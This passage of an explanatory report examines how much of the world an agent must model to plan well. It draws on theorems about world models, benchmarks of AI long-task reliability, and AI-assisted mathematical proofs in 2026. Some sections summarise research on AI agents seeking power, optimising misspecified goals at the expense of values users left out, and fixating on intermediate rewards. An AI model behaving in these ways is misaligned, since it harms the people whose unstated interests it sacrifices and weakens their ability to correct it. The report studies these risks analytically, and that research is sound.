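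In the original theorem, the agent is told its task. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that has to work out its situation from experience, so whatever it knows about the world must be in its memory.

A more basic objection is that no realistic agent is competent at every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any suboptimal agent of a common type, and any failure rate below 100%, there is a deep enough goal at which the agent fails more often than that. The paper therefore tests one transition at a time. An online purchase, for example, may depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in and submitting the form, and an agent can complete it even if its model of the rest of the site is completely wrong.

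For a 50% probability, a goal depth of 100 and a failure rate of 10%, Lu and colleagues' limit on the error is 3.7 percentage points, about half the limit from Richens and colleagues' formula. But at that failure rate the newer limit never falls below about three points, however deep the goals are, so the older formula is better for very deep goals. Lu and colleagues' test also needs the true probability to certify that the agent knows it, which restricts its use to environments that people already understand.

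*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly finds that an agent's competence at tasks built from its available actions implies only a partial model of the world. More generally, as Nayebi points out, no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions "that are never tested by the goals".

According to *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, an earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt implies that an agent that keeps achieving a single goal when conditions change must have learned the causes of whatever that goal depends on, the causes of those causes, and so on. For parcel 17, the long list of causes includes the van, its maintenance and the supply of spare parts, but leaves out most of the network.

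Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how much a policy for a single goal reveals about its environment. If an observer initially knows nothing about an environment with n states and m actions, learning the best policy gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about it. The office robot from the start of the report has 400 states. If it had four possible actions in each, its best policy would reveal 800 bits, which is very little of a full model containing 638,400 transition probabilities.

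This result applies only to perfect policies that don't use memory or randomness. It also assumes that every possible environment is equally likely, which is unrealistic for large systems. Under this assumption, if the agent had two actions to choose from, the best policy for the parcel network would contain 2^1,000,000 bits, which no agent could store. Real networks have regularities that allow much shorter policies.

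### What happens to variables the goal leaves out

An agent can ignore a variable that has no effect on its goal and still achieve the goal just as well, but the people who gave it the goal may lose a great deal if they cared about that variable and forgot to mention it.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study an agent whose goal covers only some of the things its user values. They identify exactly when continuing to optimise such a goal will make the overall outcome arbitrarily bad for the user.

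Competition for a limited resource can have this effect. Suppose a company divides 12 hours a day between driving, maintenance and drivers' rest, and each earns points equal to the base-2 logarithm of its hours. An equal division earns 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 points. If the agent's goal omits rest, the agent will move time from rest to the other two. The company's true score is about −1.5 with 36 seconds of rest a day and about −4.8 with 3.6 seconds. As rest approaches zero, the true score falls without limit, while the score the agent is maximizing keeps rising slightly. A weaker planner that left the drivers an hour of rest by mistake would do less harm.

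An efficient model could make this harder to notice. If tiredness doesn't affect deliveries within the planning horizon, a value-equivalent model can leave it out. The agent would then have no prediction of the harm for anyone to inspect.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tests nine faulty goals in four simulated environments. Some give the right things the wrong weights, some measure the wrong thing, and some measure the right thing over too small an area. In several cases, behavior changed suddenly and qualitatively as systems became more capable, so tests on weaker systems would not have revealed the problem.

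Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two remedies. The user can give the agent a goal that refers to the full state of the world, which increases the number of variables the agent must track. Or the user can keep updating the goal as problems appear, which requires tracking fewer variables at any one time but works only if people notice the harm while they can still correct it.

### Money and open options in place of detailed plans

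An agent can also shorten a long plan by acquiring something useful for many purposes. Suppose a parcel company will need one of 1,000 kinds of equipment in ten years, all equally likely. Each kind costs $1 million now or $3 million at short notice. Buying one of each now would cost $1 billion, while setting aside $3 million covers every case. The company can replace 1,000 detailed plans with one variable, its bank balance. This works only if somebody will still be selling the equipment when the company needs it.

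Alexander Turner and colleagues give a mathematical account of such resources in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose an agent can choose one of several outcomes, and each is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 1. The agent gets 1/2 on average with one outcome available, 2/3 with two, and 3/4 with three, so each extra option helps less than the one before.

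The main argument uses symmetry. Suppose the left door leads to one room and the right door to three, and the agent will stay in whichever room it chooses. If four different rewards are shuffled among the rooms, the best one is behind the right door in three-quarters of the arrangements, and in those cases the agent should take the right door. The theorem extends this to larger environments in which the options after one choice include a copy of the options after the other.

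The theorem applies to agents that act perfectly in a known environment. A 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends it to policies that are close enough to perfect. But the proportion of possible goals that favour power isn't the probability that a trained system will seek it, because training doesn't choose goals by shuffling rewards. An action that leads to more power also isn't always more likely to be the best. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* includes an example in which an action leading to a state with a power of 3/4 is less likely to be the best than one leading to a state with a power of 2/3.

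A planner that relies on general-purpose means still has to know when to stop collecting them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for the means themselves can keep an agent from pursuing its final goal. In its example, reaching the final goal earns a large reward, M, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. Staying at the intermediate goal earns M/20 at every step. If M is 1,000 and it takes 100,000 steps to get back, pursuing the final goal earns about 0.01 points a step and staying put earns 50, so the agent never moves on.

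### Whether distant events depend on only a few summaries

Wentworth argues that much of the simplification a planner needs already exists in the world. In his view, distant parts of a system affect each other only through a small number of summary variables. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its effect on an instrument across the room depends on little more than its temperature and pressure. He calls such summaries natural abstractions because any agent studying the system should find them useful, whatever its goal. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he traces his interest in such questions partly to biology, where people describe bacteria as having an internal model of their surroundings, although the actual models are simple dynamical systems.

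One reason to expect this is that details get lost as they are passed along. Suppose a clerk reports whether a parcel was late, and the message passes through 20 people who each get it wrong 10% of the time. The last person will be right only about 51% of the time. But news of a storm that closed the port will get through, because it reaches people by thousands of routes. Simon's building with many rooms becomes simpler to describe in a similar way as heat spreads through it, but Wentworth means his claim to apply much more widely.

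Chaotic systems, where tiny details can have large effects far away, are less of an exception than they seem, because an agent that can't measure those details has to rely on summaries anyway. Systems that people design to preserve details are a better counterexample. One wrong digit in a postcode can send parcel 17 to another city, and you can't find the mistake by averaging the other digits. A planner that deals with passwords, contracts or genes has to keep some details exactly, however far away their effects are.

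Nayebi proves that any two nearly perfect agents tested on the same tasks must make the same distinctions wherever they matter for decisions, if neither agent keeps more information than it needs. This result is weaker than Wentworth's claim, because the shared tasks could explain the agreement. Researchers could test the stronger claim by training agents on unrelated goals in the same world and checking whether they still learn the same summaries.

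### Whether greater capability means more variables

Greater capability can raise or lower the number of variables an agent must track. An agent that can handle more goals, deeper goals or rarer events has to know more about the world, but one that is better at describing the world can achieve any one goal with fewer variables.

The balance between these effects depends on how many variables the goals share. Suppose an agent serves 1,000 customers, and each customer's delivery depends on 50 variables. If the variables are all different, the agent has to track 50,000. If 45 of them, such as the weather and the price of fuel, are the same for everyone, it has to track only 5,045. Either way, it needs only 50 variables to plan for any one customer, as long as the deliveries don't compete for the same vans.

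A superintelligent agent with one narrow goal might therefore use a smaller model than a human dispatcher, who tracks details that turn out not to matter. An agent that had to be ready for any request would need to know far more than any person does, though it might use little of that knowledge for each plan. The hidden-variable experiment proposed earlier would need to test these cases separately, first by giving the same goal to more capable systems, and then by giving one system a wider range of goals.

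## What current AI systems show about long tasks

An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and never notices a mistake, has an even chance of getting through about 693 steps. For an even chance at a million steps, it could make only about seven errors in every ten million steps. If an agent with the original 99.9% accuracy catches and repairs 99 of every 100 mistakes, it has an even chance of getting through about 69,300 steps.

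Researchers have tested AI systems on several kinds of long tasks, from adding numbers to proving theorems. How well the systems do depends heavily on how soon they can find out they have made a mistake.

### Carrying out somebody else's plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic to argue that short tests understate progress. If p is the chance of getting each step right, the longest task a model completes with probability s is

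H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If a model's per-step success rate p rises from 99% to 99.9%, the number of steps H it can complete with a 50% chance of success rises from 69 to 693. A gain of less than one percentage point on a one-step test therefore makes the model useful for tasks ten times as long.

One study tested models on a task that needed no planning. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number to each five-letter word in it. On each turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first.

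The models also made more mistakes as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns that each model could see. The more errors they put in, the worse the model did at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, though newer models have since replaced both.

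These results support the claim that small gains in reliability compound over a long task, which is one part of the case that a superintelligence would plan better than people. They can't show whether a model would find a good plan, because the test supplied one.

### Time horizons and half-lives

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later measurements put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*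 (May 2026), METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model plans 12 hours ahead, because most of the tasks are software problems that a computer can score, and a model can often run its code and fix whatever fails.

The horizon is also much shorter if the model has to be more reliable. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and only 27 minutes at 80%. The 50% estimate was very uncertain, ranging from under two hours to over twenty.

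The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of METR's earlier results in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). It assumes that an AI agent has a constant hazard rate, which here means a fixed chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. The agent's success rate then halves each time the task length increases by a fixed amount, called the half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 0.4% of eight-hour tasks. It would complete 80% of 19-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon would be a little under a third of its 50% horizon.

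By that rule, Opus 4.5 should have had an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. One objection to Ord's model is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and so in hazard. Averaging over different hazards gives a success rate that falls quickly at first and then slowly, as with the unknown deadlines in Sozou's formula. If a model with a 50% horizon of one hour followed that formula, its 80% horizon would be 15 minutes, but it would still complete 11% of eight-hour tasks. Ord noted that people do better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts, perhaps because they are better at repairing earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues instead found a hazard that rises as errors accumulate.

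The dispute matters for very long plans because a system with a one-hour half-life has almost no chance of completing a week's work under Ord's model, but sometimes succeeds under the alternative. Under either model, longer horizons are evidence that machines are catching up with people on tasks with quick feedback, which Barak and Edelman already expected.

### A million moves without an error

A system called MAKER completed a far longer task with a small, cheap model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. The shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER got every one right. Leading models that tried to write out all the moves by themselves had usually failed beyond five or six discs.

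MAKER calls the model separately for each move. Each call gives the model the current position of the discs, the previous move and a written strategy, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The system repeats the same call until one answer has appeared three more times than any other. It discards badly formatted answers and very long ones, because these are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones.

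If each vote is right with probability p, the system requires a lead of k votes, and there are s steps, the chance of finishing without an error is at least

[1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k]^(−s)

If each vote is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing all the moves, and requiring a lead of four gives a 99% chance. If each vote is right only 90% of the time, a lead of eight still gives a 98% chance. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

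Dividing up the task is essential. If each model call made 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, two calls would rarely produce the same correct sequence, and the whole task would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. Mistakes must also vary between calls, because a mistake that the model makes every time would win the vote. One move took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

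People gave MAKER the strategy and the starting position, and decided what counted as a step. A few lines of ordinary code could have produced the same moves. Meyerson and colleagues say they were testing execution, and leave open how a system could work out for itself the best way to divide a task.

MAKER is still good evidence that good planners ignore most variables. Each call ignores up to a million earlier moves and works better as a result. But the Tower of Hanoi is ideal for this approach, since the position of the discs contains everything that matters for the next move. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents a mathematical theory of systems that, like MAKER, check small parts of a task separately. The theory doesn't cover AI systems that debate one another, because their messages can be persuasive but wrong.

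### Random mistakes and consistent ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how much of a model's error voting could remove. They use a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Incoherence here means variance divided by total error. Suppose a depot needs 100 vans. One system always orders 110, and another orders 90 or 110 at random. Both have an average squared error of 100, but the first has an incoherence of 0 and the second has an incoherence of 1. Averaging many attempts would correct only the second system's error.

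Researchers gave models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini the same science questions, coding tasks and safety tests at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even between long and short attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. In a family of models of different sizes, variance made up a smaller share of the larger models' error on easy questions. On the hardest questions it tended to make up a larger share, though that trend was noisy.

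Incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise even as performance improves. If bias² falls from 60 to 10 and variance falls from 40 to 20, total error drops from 100 to 30, while incoherence rises from 40% to 67%. The larger models made fewer errors overall.

The experiments give reason to doubt that a more capable system will automatically pursue one long plan consistently. They are weaker evidence that it would plan badly, since combining several attempts reduced incoherence. A company can compare thirty drafts of a plan this way, but it can't launch the same product thirty times and average the results. The experiments also used models from 2025, and they could test incoherence only on tasks with a known right answer.

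### A simulated vending business

Running a business is more like the long plans that the three views disagree about. In Vending-Bench, a simulation from the company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine by emailing suppliers, setting prices and restocking. In the first version, from 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried it finished with $844. But in its worst run, Claude finished with less than it started with. When a run went wrong, the model had typically treated an order as delivered before it arrived, then made more mistakes instead of checking.

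The second version lasts a simulated year. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000. Newer models have replaced both, but the estimate suggests that better planning could earn much more in this business. This is only modest evidence against the view that greater intelligence adds little to long plans, because the simulation's rules don't change and the model sees its sales every day, while a real business can spend years on a product before its first sale.

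### The proofs of autumn 2026

The longest work by AI systems so far is in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how evenly prime numbers are spread. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), the proof had 17.4 million lines of Lean code. If a single wrong line would ruin the proof and nothing caught mistakes, an even chance of success would require no more than about four errors per 100 million lines.

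The next day, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematics library, and the organisation that develops Lean certified that the statement and proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checking programs. Aaronson notes that Lean has had bugs that allowed false proofs, but he expects this proof to stand. By then, the several AI results that had needed to be retracted all lacked a Lean proof.

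In September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, with a fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, and another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* explains that the proof applies a smooth outside force to the fluid, which the official problem allows.

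Neither result has yet earned the $1 million prize that the Clay Mathematics Institute offers for each problem. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the institute describes the Riemann announcement as historic but expects understanding the proof to be "arduous". It still refers to the Navier–Stokes results as claims.

If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did about 100 years of work in total. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, so each agent sent about three messages an hour on average and wrote about 48,000 tokens per message. The work must have divided into parts that needed little contact with each other, like the rooms in Simon's building. OpenAI had first run nearly 100 agents for 50 hours on a related problem.

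The Riemann proof was also far longer than necessary. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut it to about 76,000 lines. The 250,000-page written version that Alpöge had mentioned turned out to be a joke. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein has explained the central argument in 15 steps, and that nobody had documented a fundamental error. The cut of more than 99% fits the view that a good plan needs far fewer parts than the search for it produces. But the search came first, and only a machine could have produced its 17.4 million correct lines.

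People also chose the problems and some of the strategy. Alpöge writes that he thought of combining two methods and guided Claude to a suitable setting, after which Claude "far outpaced me". His timeline covers about six weeks, starting with an OpenAI result from early October. The origin of the strategy behind the Navier–Stokes proof is disputed. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked with Alpöge on similar equations, asked whether OpenAI had learned its approach from their unpublished research. OpenAI's chief executive replied that the approaches appear to differ.

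### What a checker contributes

A proof checker like Lean is more useful than a vote. Voting fails if the model usually gets a step wrong, but with a checker, the model has to get it right only once. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds 10% of the time and the checker always recognises a correct one. A million steps then take about ten million attempts. Mistakes increase the number of attempts, but they no longer compound.

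A checker such as Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but it doesn't choose the steps or show whether they lead toward a proof, so it guides the search less than the clicks on Simon's faulty safe do. Mathematicians and AI systems have other signs of progress, such as proofs of weaker versions of a theorem. Aaronson mentions that AI had already proved a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis says that certain points all lie on a line, and the weaker version limits how far they can stray from it.

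People also had to confirm that the formal statement was the right one, as with the proofs about the exponential time hypothesis. They could do this because the statement is short. Nobody can write an equally precise statement of what it means to run a company well for ten years.

The proofs are the best evidence so far that machines can outplan people at large scale when they can check their steps. They came much sooner than expected. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that shortly before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis around 2035, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. But the proofs don't refute Barak and Edelman, who count any result that people can judge immediately as a short-term goal. Hard planning problems also remain hard, since even the algorithms that refuted the exponential time hypothesis are far too slow for the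 worst cases with a million variables.

### Slow and noisy feedback

According to Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky responded to the Riemann proof by saying that its methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which he says includes making better AI. If he is right, success on checkable problems could indirectly help with problems that nobody can check, because the improved systems might be better at those too.

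Most long plans outside mathematics are hard to test. Suppose a new pricing rule raises a depot's weekly profit by 1%, but profits vary by about 10% from week to week for other reasons. A company comparing one depot that uses the rule with one that doesn't would need about 1,570 weeks, or 30 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. With 1,570 depots in each group, it could run an equally good test in a week, if their profits varied independently. A large parcel company could therefore learn quickly about prices, but 10,000 agents couldn't speed up a test of a strategy that the company can try only once. The agents could try the strategy in a simulation, but running the simulation more often wouldn't correct any consistent error in it.

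Some evidence suggests that success carries over to less tidy work. METR found in its original 2025 paper on time horizons that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones, such as tasks where the situation changes or mistakes are hard to undo, but were improving on both at a similar rate. AI systems have also caught up with superforecasters on questions about the next few months. Neither result covers the multi-year spans that Barak and Edelman have in mind.

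Researchers could use mathematics to test how much success on long tasks depends on feedback. They could give models of different strengths the same unproved theorems and vary only the timing and accuracy of Lean's verdicts on their proofs. One group would get each verdict immediately, another would get verdicts once a day, and a third would get verdicts that were wrong one time in ten. If the stronger models kept their lead in all three groups, that would support the view that a superintelligence would outplan people even where feedback is poor. If their lead shrank towards zero as feedback got worse, that would support Barak and Edelman's view. The researchers could also record which earlier results each model used. If the stronger models kept their lead by splitting proofs into parts that depended on only a few earlier results, that would support the view that good planners ignore most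 variables.

Proving theorems involves no competitors, and the problem doesn't change during the work, so researchers would need to repeat the test in a simulated parcel company. They could delay the sales figures by a day, a month or a year and add rivals that respond to the planner's moves. A computer can simulate ten years in far less time, but the results would apply to real companies only as far as the simulation resembled one.
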